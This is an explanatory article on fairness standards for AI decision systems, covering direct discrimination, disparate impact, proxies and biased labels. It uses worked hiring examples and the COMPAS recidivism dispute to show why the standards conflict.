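# Fairness standards for AI systems: choosing one, and detecting direct discrimination and disparate impact

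## What is a fairness standard, and how does direct discrimination differ from disparate impact?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, and of how to measure and correct unfair treatment. Employers use AI systems to screen job applications, lenders to judge creditworthiness, and courts to inform bail decisions. Such a system can be accurate on average and still serve one group badly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data carry the effects of redlining, the old practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods.

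A fairness standard is a formal condition on a system's decisions or errors that must hold across groups or between individuals. For example, a standard might require a hiring screen to pass men and women at the same rate, or to reject qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. Researchers have proposed dozens of these conditions, and a system that meets one will often fail another.

### Classifiers and their errors

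Most of the systems in question are classifiers, which assign each case to a class, such as "invite" or "reject". A classifier usually turns the recorded facts about a person, called features, into a score, and then compares the score with a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, illustrates this with the body mass index, a score computed from height and weight. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a crude classifier. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An employer who thinks a bad hire is much worse than a missed good one will set it high.

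An AI system learns its scoring rule from past cases. Each case has a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, such as whether a former recruit earned a good review after a year. The label can differ from the true outcome. Because developers use labels both to train the system and to count its errors, faulty labels can cause errors and also keep developers from detecting them. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome.

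A confusion matrix sorts cases into four cells by comparing each decision with the outcome. In hiring, a true positive is a suitable applicant whom the screen selects, and a false negative is a suitable applicant whom it rejects. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom it selects, and a true negative is an unsuitable applicant whom it rejects. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants who are selected, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who are selected. In lending, "positive" often means a predicted default, which reverses the sense of all four terms.

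A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by country. The main American employment discrimination statute names race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while the UK's *Equality Act 2010* names nine characteristics, including age, disability and sexual orientation.

### A hiring screen with two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to an employer. Among them, 500 from group A and 300 from group B are suited to the work. The employer's screen passes 80% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited applicants in both groups.

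| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suited (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Suited and selected (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Suited and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuited and selected (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Unsuited and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| Selected in all (selection rate) | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |

The screen has the same error rates in both groups, which is what a standard called equalised odds requires. A suited applicant has an 80% chance of passing whichever group she belongs to, and the screen gets 800 of every 1,000 cases right in each group. But it passes half of group A and only 38% of group B. The share of successful candidates who are suited also differs, at 80% for A (400 of 500) and 63% for B (240 of 380).

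The gap in selection rates follows from the gap in base rates. If a share *b* of a group is suited, the screen selects 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) of the group, or 0.2 + 0.6*b*. The base rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the selection rates differ by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The figures of 500 and 300 suited people are assumptions. A real employer has only its records, and would first have to check whether they are accurate.

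### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Suppose the employer's system takes ten points off the score of every applicant from group B. An applicant from B with the same experience and qualifications as one from A may then miss an interview because of her group. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids an employer to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". EU and UK law call it direct discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines it as less favourable treatment than another person gets, or would get, in a comparable situation.

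A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group. Bains, a civil rights lawyer, recounts the standard example in a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American advocacy coalition. At a power plant in North Carolina, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two written aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. The rule applied to everyone, but Black workers met the requirements far less often than white workers because the state had long given Black children worse schooling. The requirements were also unrelated to the skills the jobs required. The US Supreme Court held in 1971 that the rule was unlawful.

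The EU and UK name for this is indirect discrimination. Acas, the British workplace advice and conciliation service, explains that an employer can discriminate in this way even by applying one policy to all its staff, if the policy leaves people who share a protected characteristic worse off. The term doesn't quite match the American one, because a rule that puts a group at a disadvantage is not indirect discrimination if it is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. "Disparate impact" can refer to the effect alone, and American courts ask separately whether the employer can justify it. The 12-point gap in the hiring example is a disparate impact in this sense, but the table doesn't show whether it is lawful.

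Evidence of direct discrimination concerns the reason for a decision, such as whether an applicant would have got the interview if she had belonged to the other group. Disparate impact concerns results, and can be detected only by counting them for each group. Either can occur without the other. The screen in the example may have produced its gap without ever using group membership. Conversely, Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates are equal, even though individuals in that group still face a different decision rule from everyone else.

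### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting race, sex or religion from the data may not make a system fair, because the remaining features may hold the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) points out this flaw, but also credits the approach with a "compelling simplicity".

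Deleting group membership from the data does not prevent disparate impact, because a neutral rule can fall more heavily on one group without using that information. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have shut out just as many Black workers if the company had never recorded race.

Deleting the protected attribute removes the simplest route to direct discrimination, but it leaves proxies, which are recorded features that carry information about that attribute. Some are obvious, like a first name, or a postcode in a segregated city. Others reveal very little individually. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that visiting Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States, far too slightly to identify anyone's gender, but that a whole browsing history contains many such correlations. If the average of a normally distributed feature differs between two equally large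 groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing someone's group from that feature alone succeeds 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind, the best guess succeeds about 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. If a system relied on the protected attribute before its deletion, retraining it on the remaining features will tend to produce nearly the same decisions through proxies.

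Language models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés that don't include names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders, leaving the qualifications unchanged. Language models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Across the 18 models studied, hiring decisions tended to favour résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

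Languages revealed ethnicity the most, but deleting them as well would not reliably hide it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés that listed English as the only language. The models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They always identified it when the cues were explicit, and their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest. This information hardly affected the screening scores, where any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting test had little chance of finding a difference.

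So a system may be able to infer an attribute without acting on it, but some systems do act on it. *PopResume* (2026), a causal audit of résumé screeners, found that the protected attribute had a direct effect on the score in 49 of 80 cases where the résumés did not state it. The available clues included names, which may partly explain why this result differs from Chen and Xiao's. Finding a proxy shows only that a system could use the attribute, so an auditor has to test separately whether it does.

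Legitimate qualifications can be proxies too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports an attempt to correct every decision that an audit had flagged as biased in Adult, a widely used US income dataset. The ratio between the two sexes' selection rates rose from 0.078 to 0.449, where 1 would mean equal rates. Much of the remaining gap came through education and hours worked. An employer may have good reason to consider both, but part of the gap will persist as long as it does.

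### Unrepresentative data and biased labels

Deleting a column also leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. A common worry is that the data contain too few members of some group for the system to learn about them. Bains cites facial recognition tools that worked almost perfectly on lighter-skinned men but repeatedly failed on darker-skinned women, probably for this reason.

The labels may also record past treatment instead of merit or need. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to mark women's résumés down. A US health care algorithm used past spending to measure medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. In the hiring example, if managers' reviews had failed to recognise a fifth of the suited people in group B, the records would show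 a base rate of 24% instead of 30%, and a model that fitted those records perfectly would reproduce the managers' mistake.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared these causes by experiment. They took eight pairings of a dataset and a protected attribute and damaged the training data in controlled ways. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group; in others they changed that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap in true positive rates on data they had left alone. They also measured the strength of the proxies, by how well the other features predicted the attribute (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Five of the eight pairings show the pattern:

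| Data and attribute | Gap, no damage | Gap, group absent from training | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| NIH (chest disease), gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Crime (violent crime rate), ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
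| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing every member of a group from the training data made little difference in most cases. Biased labels did far more harm, mainly where the data contained strong proxies for group membership. A model can apply a group's unfair labels to that group alone only if it can tell the group apart. With weak proxies, the damage spreads over everyone, which lowers the true positive rate for both groups and changes the gap between them little. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the attribute, biased labels widened the gap less. Removing proxies can therefore help, even though removing the attribute alone does little.

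These results also weaken the case for the usual advice to collect more data on the neglected group. With a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight pairings when the training data left the group out, although five of those six differences were within the normal variation between runs. The experiments treat the original datasets as unbiased, but the labels in records of reoffending or income may already have been skewed.

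A disparity can also appear after a system goes into use. A hiring tool trained on one company's staff may work badly at another company or in another region. A system's predictions can also affect the data it later uses. Bains describes policing models that send more officers to a district, where they make more arrests. Those arrests enter the data as evidence of more crime, so the models send still more officers, regardless of the true crime rate.

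## What does each fairness standard require?

Most fairness standards use four facts about an applicant: her group *G*, whether she is truly suited (*Y* = 1) or unsuited (*Y* = 0), whether the screen selects her (*D* = 1) or rejects her (*D* = 0), and the score *S* used to make that decision. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is group A's selection rate, the probability that the screen selects a member of that group.

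Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, sort the standards that compare groups into three families. Independence means that the decision is statistically unrelated to group membership. Separation means that the two are unrelated among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency means that the true outcome is unrelated to group membership among people with the same decision or score. The hiring screen meets only the standards based on separation:

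| Standard | Family | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independence | Share of applicants selected | 500/1,000 = 50% | 380/1,000 = 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Separation | Share of suited applicants selected | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Separation | The same, and share of unsuited applicants selected | 80%, and 100/500 = 20% | 80%, and 140/700 = 20% | Yes |
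| Predictive parity | Sufficiency | Share of those selected who are suited | 400/500 = 80% | 240/380 = 63% | No |

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

Looser versions allow a gap up to a chosen size, or set a minimum for the ratio between the two rates. The ratio here is 38/50, or 0.76, just under the 0.8 minimum in the American four-fifths rule.

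Equal selection rates do not guarantee equally careful selection. An employer could pick the best 440 applicants from group A and choose 440 from group B at random. Only about 132 of the recruits from B would be suited to the job, and their poor results would then seem to justify rejecting people from B in future. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warns that an employer might do it on purpose. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that demographic parity rules out even a perfect screen, which would select exactly the 500 suited people in A and the 300 in B. Some defenders of demographic parity answer that all groups have an equal claim to the jobs, so each should get its proportional share.

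Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some factor *W* that the employer may legitimately consider:

P(*D* = 1 | *W* = *w*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *W* = *w*, *G* = B), for every value *w*.

Suppose 600 applicants from A and 360 from B hold a trade certificate, and the screen passes 70% of holders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. It selects 420 + 80 = 500 people from A and 252 + 128 = 380 from B, as before, but it now meets the standard. The result depends on the choice of *W*. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that an employer can discriminate by demanding more education than a job needs, and that comparing only people with equal education would then hide the discrimination. Duke Power's rule would have passed this test because it treated Black and white workers the same if they had the same diploma and test results.

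### Equal error rates

Equalised odds requires two equalities:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B)

Equal opportunity requires only the first line, equal true positive rates. The standard that requires only the second line, equal false positive rates, is often called predictive equality. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) has a clause on each of these three standards and another on demographic parity. Equal opportunity constrains only how suited applicants are treated, so a lender that meets it may still approve future defaulters from one group at a higher rate than those from another.

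A perfect screen always meets both standards. But faulty labels can conceal unequal error rates. If managers overlook a fifth of the suited people in group B, as in the earlier variation, a screen that passes 80% of the 240 people recorded as suited and 20% of the rest has equal error rates according to their records. But it passes 192 of the 240 and 12 of the 60 whom the managers overlooked, which is 68% of the suited people in B, against 80% in A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept the point but reply that bad labels are just as much a reason not to train the system at all. They suggest that if nobody can agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop using such a system.

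Another objection is that equalising error rates makes predictions worse for some people, because the most accurate predictor usually has different error rates in each group when base rates differ. Supporters respond that unequal error rates show which group the system's mistakes harm most, and that measuring them gives the organisation a reason to collect better data on that group.

### Reaching equalised odds after training

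Hardt, Price and Srebro's method turns an existing score into decisions that meet equalised odds, without retraining. The developer first tries every threshold in each group and plots the resulting true positive rates against the false positive rates, which gives the group's ROC curve. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. With one threshold for each group, that is possible only where the two curves cross, and they may not cross at a useful point. Choosing randomly between two thresholds, however, can give a group any pair of rates on the straight line between the two thresholds' points. The developer can then reach any pair of rates that lies under both curves and is no worse than chance, and picks the pair with the lowest expected loss.

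For example, suppose that in group B a threshold of 60 passes 80% of suited and 20% of unsuited applicants. In group A the score is more accurate:

| Threshold in group A | Suited applicants passed | Unsuited applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% (350) | 10% (50) |
| 60 | 85% (425) | 18% (90) |
| 50 | 90% (450) | 30% (150) |

To match group B, the employer selects everyone in A who scores above 70, rejects everyone below 50, and selects a random half of those in between. The middle range contains 100 suited and 100 unsuited applicants. The employer therefore selects 350 + 50 = 400 suited and 50 + 50 = 100 unsuited applicants, the same figures as in the original example.

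The lottery makes decisions about group A less accurate than a plain threshold of 60 would, and it does not benefit group B. Under equalised odds, every group gets the accuracy of the group that the score predicts worst. Equal opportunity avoids this because the developer can normally match the true positive rates with one fixed threshold for each group.

Hardt and colleagues compared the standards on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that lending is profitable at any score where at least 82% of people avoid default. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. With the single threshold, Black applicants who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white or Asian applicants who would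 not have defaulted. To make the standards easier to tell apart, the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts. At the usual cutoff, about 18% of people defaulted by this measure, against about 2% for new loans, so the profit percentages are not estimates of a real lender's costs.

The method is still in use, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls this kind of adjustment a standard tool. But the lottery can give different answers to two people in the same group with the same score, and *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) notes that the randomisation has discouraged people from using the method. Another common objection is that setting different thresholds for different groups may itself count as direct discrimination in law. Hardt and colleagues recommend the method only when an organisation can no longer improve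 its features or collect more data. They also argue that it rightly puts the burden of poor prediction on the organisation, because the organisation, unlike the applicants, can do something about it.

### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity reverses the order of the question. It starts from the people selected and compares how many of them are suited:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B)

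*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the share of suited people among those rejected to be equal across groups. The hiring screen fails this requirement too, because 20% of the people it rejects from group A are suited (100 of 500), compared with 10% from group B (60 of 620).

Calibration within groups is the corresponding standard for scores:

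P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group *g*.

Among people in each group who score 0.8, 80% must be suited. This figure describes those people collectively, not any one applicant's chances.

A score can be perfectly calibrated within groups and still lead to decisions that fail predictive parity. Imagine that the employer's screen had used the following score, with a threshold of 0.3:

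| Score | Group A: applicants (suited) | Group B: applicants (suited) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 (400) | 220 (176) |
| 0.40 | none | 160 (64) |
| 0.20 | 500 (100) | 220 (44) |
| 0.04 | none | 400 (16) |

Each score is correct in both groups, but the share of selected people who are suited depends on the mix of scores above the threshold, which differs between the groups. Everyone selected from A scores 0.8, while those selected from B include 160 people who score 0.4. As a result, 80% of those selected from A are again suited, compared with 63% from B.

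If the employer raised the threshold for B to 0.5, it would select 220 people from B, of whom 80% are suited, but it would reject 124 of the group's 300 suited applicants instead of 60. It would still not meet Benger and Ligett's stricter standard, because 16% of the people rejected from B would be suited, compared with 20% in A. To meet that standard without changing any decision about group A, the employer would have to select about 167 of the 220 top scorers in B at random and reject the others. Only 44% of the suited people in B would then be selected.

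Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved that no general method can convert every calibrated score into decisions that meet predictive parity. Benger and Ligett gave an algorithm that finds the best lottery where one exists.

Sufficiency may also require very little of a developer. Ordinary training often produces a calibrated score without any attempt at fairness, if the model can infer group membership. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A calibrated score also doesn't have to be informative. A score of 0.3 for every applicant in group B is calibrated within B, and with a threshold of 0.4 it excludes the entire group. In the standard's favour, a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it, and Benger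 and Ligett point out that sufficiency is compatible with accuracy, while independence and separation generally require sacrificing some accuracy.

### Individual fairness

All the standards so far compare averages, so a screen can meet them and still treat one particular person badly. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should instead treat similar people similarly. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the screen selects applicant *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure, from 0 to 1, how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job. Individual fairness then requires

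|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), for every pair of applicants.

If two people are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it selects one of two nearly identical applicants and rejects the other, so the classifier has to use probabilities. A screen that gives everyone the same chance meets the standard trivially. The organisation can use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the screen that best serves its aims while meeting the standard.

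The system that took ten points off every applicant from group B would fail this standard if *d* counted equally qualified applicants as identical. The standard can still allow a gap in selection rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap it allows equals the average distance between paired members of the two groups, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. A screen that meets the standard could produce the 12-point gap in the hiring example only if this distance were at least 0.12. If it is much larger, individual fairness gives the weaker group little protection.

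This standard depends on *d*, and nobody has a ready-made measure of how similar two job applicants are. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) argues that even writing the measure down could be infeasible for a large population, and proposes a weaker guarantee that a developer can prove. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the same difficulty and mentions one suggested solution, asking a human arbiter.

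Dwork and colleagues reply that lenders and universities already rely on such measures, such as credit scores. They want these measures made public, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose them and revise them over time. A measure may also include a deliberate correction, as when a college adds points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Publishing a measure would open the judgement behind it to challenge, but wouldn't settle it. People could still disagree about whether a good exam result from a poor school is "similar" to a better one from a rich school, which is much the same dispute that the standard was meant to resolve.

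### Counterfactual fairness

Comparisons between groups also cannot show why a disparity exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two invented cases. In the first, the most accurate score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, it relies only on income, which directly affects whether people repay their loans but also differs between the groups. They chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. The two scores therefore either both meet or both fail any standard calculated from only those three variables, although only the first looks like profiling. Distinguishing the two cases requires assumptions about what causes the disparity.

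Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, build a standard on such assumptions. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had she belonged to a different group. For a member of group A with features *x*, the requirement is

P(*D*(A) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*D*(B) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A),

where *D*(B) is the decision she would have received as a member of B. Calculating it takes a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from group membership and from unobserved background factors. The analyst uses a person's record to estimate her background factors, changes her group in the equations, and then recalculates her features and the decision. This goes further than editing one field in her file. If belonging to B would have meant a worse school, her test results change as well.

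Deleting a protected attribute can create unfairness. In a car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race overcharges that group. If the insurer knows each customer's race, it can work out how much of the preference for red comes from aggression and charge for that alone.

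The simplest way to meet the standard is to use only factors that the protected attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues tried this by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that test scores and grades depend on race, sex and an unobserved quantity called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. Predicting from estimated knowledge gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature. A second version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918. Meeting the standard therefore raised the error by 5% to 6%, if the assumed causes are right.

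A screen that selects exactly the suited applicants always satisfies equalised odds, but it can violate counterfactual fairness. If fewer people in group B are suited because the state gave them worse schools, some rejected applicants would have been suited had they belonged to group A, so the screen is counterfactually unfair. If the base rates differ for a reason unconnected with group membership, the screen may be counterfactually fair. We can't tell from the hiring figures alone which explanation is correct.

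Kusner and colleagues concede that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments, because many sets of equations fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that somebody must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how close each is to the real one. Some critics also doubt that race or sex can be a cause at all, since nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else about her the same. Kusner and colleagues answer that analysts should treat the model as provisional and can require approximate fairness under several rival models. They regard "race" as shorthand for more specific things, some of which experimenters can vary, such as the name on a job application.

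Bian and You point out that the standard treats every effect of the protected attribute as illegitimate. Broader versions block only the causal routes that someone has judged discriminatory, so an employer might still consider, for example, a relevant qualification that is less common in one group.

Researchers disagree about how much causal modeling adds to demographic parity. In the law school model, knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so a score based only on knowledge does too, and any single threshold then satisfies demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the general claim in its title, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies it. The equivalence does hold for simple scores like those in the law school study, where the background factors are independent of the group.

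### Standards for many overlapping subgroups

A screen can be fair to each race and to each sex but unfair to people of a particular race and sex. Suppose that half the suited applicants in each group are women, and that the screen selects them as follows:

| | Suited men selected | Suited women selected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 215 of 250 (86%) | 185 of 250 (74%) | 80% |
| Group B | 105 of 150 (70%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 80% |
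| Both groups | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80% |

Equal opportunity holds between the groups and between the sexes, yet a qualified man from group B has a 70% chance of a favorable decision and a qualified woman from group B has a 90% chance.

In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a standard for this problem, called subgroup fairness, which covers many overlapping subgroups at once. As Bian and You set it out, the version for false positives multiplies the difference between a subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the whole population who are unsuited members of that subgroup. The product must not exceed a small limit, γ. In the same calculation for true positives, the suited men of group B are 150 of the 2,000 people, or 0.075, and their true positive rate differs from the overall rate by 0.10. The product is 0.0075, so the screen passes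 if γ is 0.01.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends calibration similarly. The score must be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every subgroup in a chosen collection. In the calibrated score above, 176 of the 220 people from B who score 0.8 are suited. Suppose these 220 people are 110 men and 110 women, and 95 of the men and 81 of the women are suited. The score would then be right for group B as a whole, but too low for its men (86% are suited) and too high for its women (74%).

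The weighting in subgroup fairness allows a small subgroup to suffer a large disparity without breaching the limit. The argument for accepting this is that many subgroups are too small for a meaningful error rate. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 complete combinations, so the 2,000 applicants in the example would average about two in each. But a short list of subgroups, fixed in advance, may leave out the one the system treats worst.

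*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) derives the subgroups from the data. Its method repeatedly divides people by whichever characteristic best separates cases where a model's predictions are too high from cases where they are too low, and stops when the remaining differences could easily be chance. In six models that predicted death after a heart attack, accuracy consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Estimates for small subgroups are unstable here too, so Neher and Wolfson recommend repeating the analysis without the smallest ones to see which disparities persist.

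## Why can one system not meet every standard?

The hiring screen meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. No screen, however well engineered, can meet all three standards while 50% of group A and 30% of group B are suited to the job. Researchers proved several results of this kind in 2016 and 2017, during a public argument about a criminal justice tool. Both sides of that argument used the same data to support their case.

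### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with each defendant's arrests over the next two years. It counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". As in lending, a positive here is a predicted bad outcome, so a false positive harms the defendant.

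| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

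ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. The company, Northpointe, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It appealed to predictive parity (the last row of the table), since a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Northpointe called the unequal error rates a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently, as Green (2021) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*.

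Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and confirmed both sides' findings. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above, but its error rates differed between Black and white defendants at every cutoff. The gap was still large at 7, the cutoff proposed by some critics who thought 4 was too low. Differences in criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

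The data have faults too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the figures for predictive parity but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding of unequal error rates still holds. The records also count only crimes that led to an arrest, and many never do. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every row of the table could be misleading.

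### How the base rate ties the other rates together

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that follows from the confusion matrix. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who are suited, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* applicants, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates.

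The group has *pN* suited applicants, so the screen selects TPR × *pN* of them. For each suited person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuited ones. When PPV is 80%, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one unsuited person for every four suited. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* unsuited applicants gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

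If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. This accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in COMPAS. If the tool had had the same PPV and true positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants, because their base rate was 51% rather than 39%.

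In the hiring example, group A has a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20%, a PPV of 80% and a selection rate of 50%. If the employer leaves those decisions alone and tries to match two of the four rates in group B, it gets these results:

| Rates matched to group A | Suited people selected in B (of 300) | Unsuited people selected in B (of 700) | Remaining rates in B |
|---|---|---|---|
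| TPR and FPR | 240 | 140 | PPV 63%, selection rate 38% |
| TPR and PPV | 240 | 60 | FPR 8.6%, selection rate 30% |
| TPR and selection rate | 240 | 260 | FPR 37%, PPV 48% |
| FPR and PPV | 560 needed | 140 | Impossible |
| PPV and selection rate | 400 needed | 100 | Impossible |

The first row shows the original screen. In the second, the employer has raised PPV in group B to 80% without losing any suited applicants, which requires a more accurate screen for B than for A. The false positive rate in B falls from 20% to 8.6%, so an unsuited applicant from A is now more than twice as likely to pass as one from B. The gap in selection rates also grows from 12 to 20 percentage points.

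The last two rows are impossible only because the employer selects so many people from A. Using the calibrated score from the previous section, the employer could instead select 220 people who score 0.8 from each group. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 22% and a PPV of 80%, which would satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. But the employer would select 59% of the suited people in B and only 35% of those in A.

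Equalizing the wrong two measures can make a third much worse. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of those who went on to reoffend. Leaving the error rates unequal also does harm. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend get a larger average penalty than white defendants who would not reoffend. The difference is the added amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. At the rates in the table, a rating that added a year would make that difference about two and a half months.

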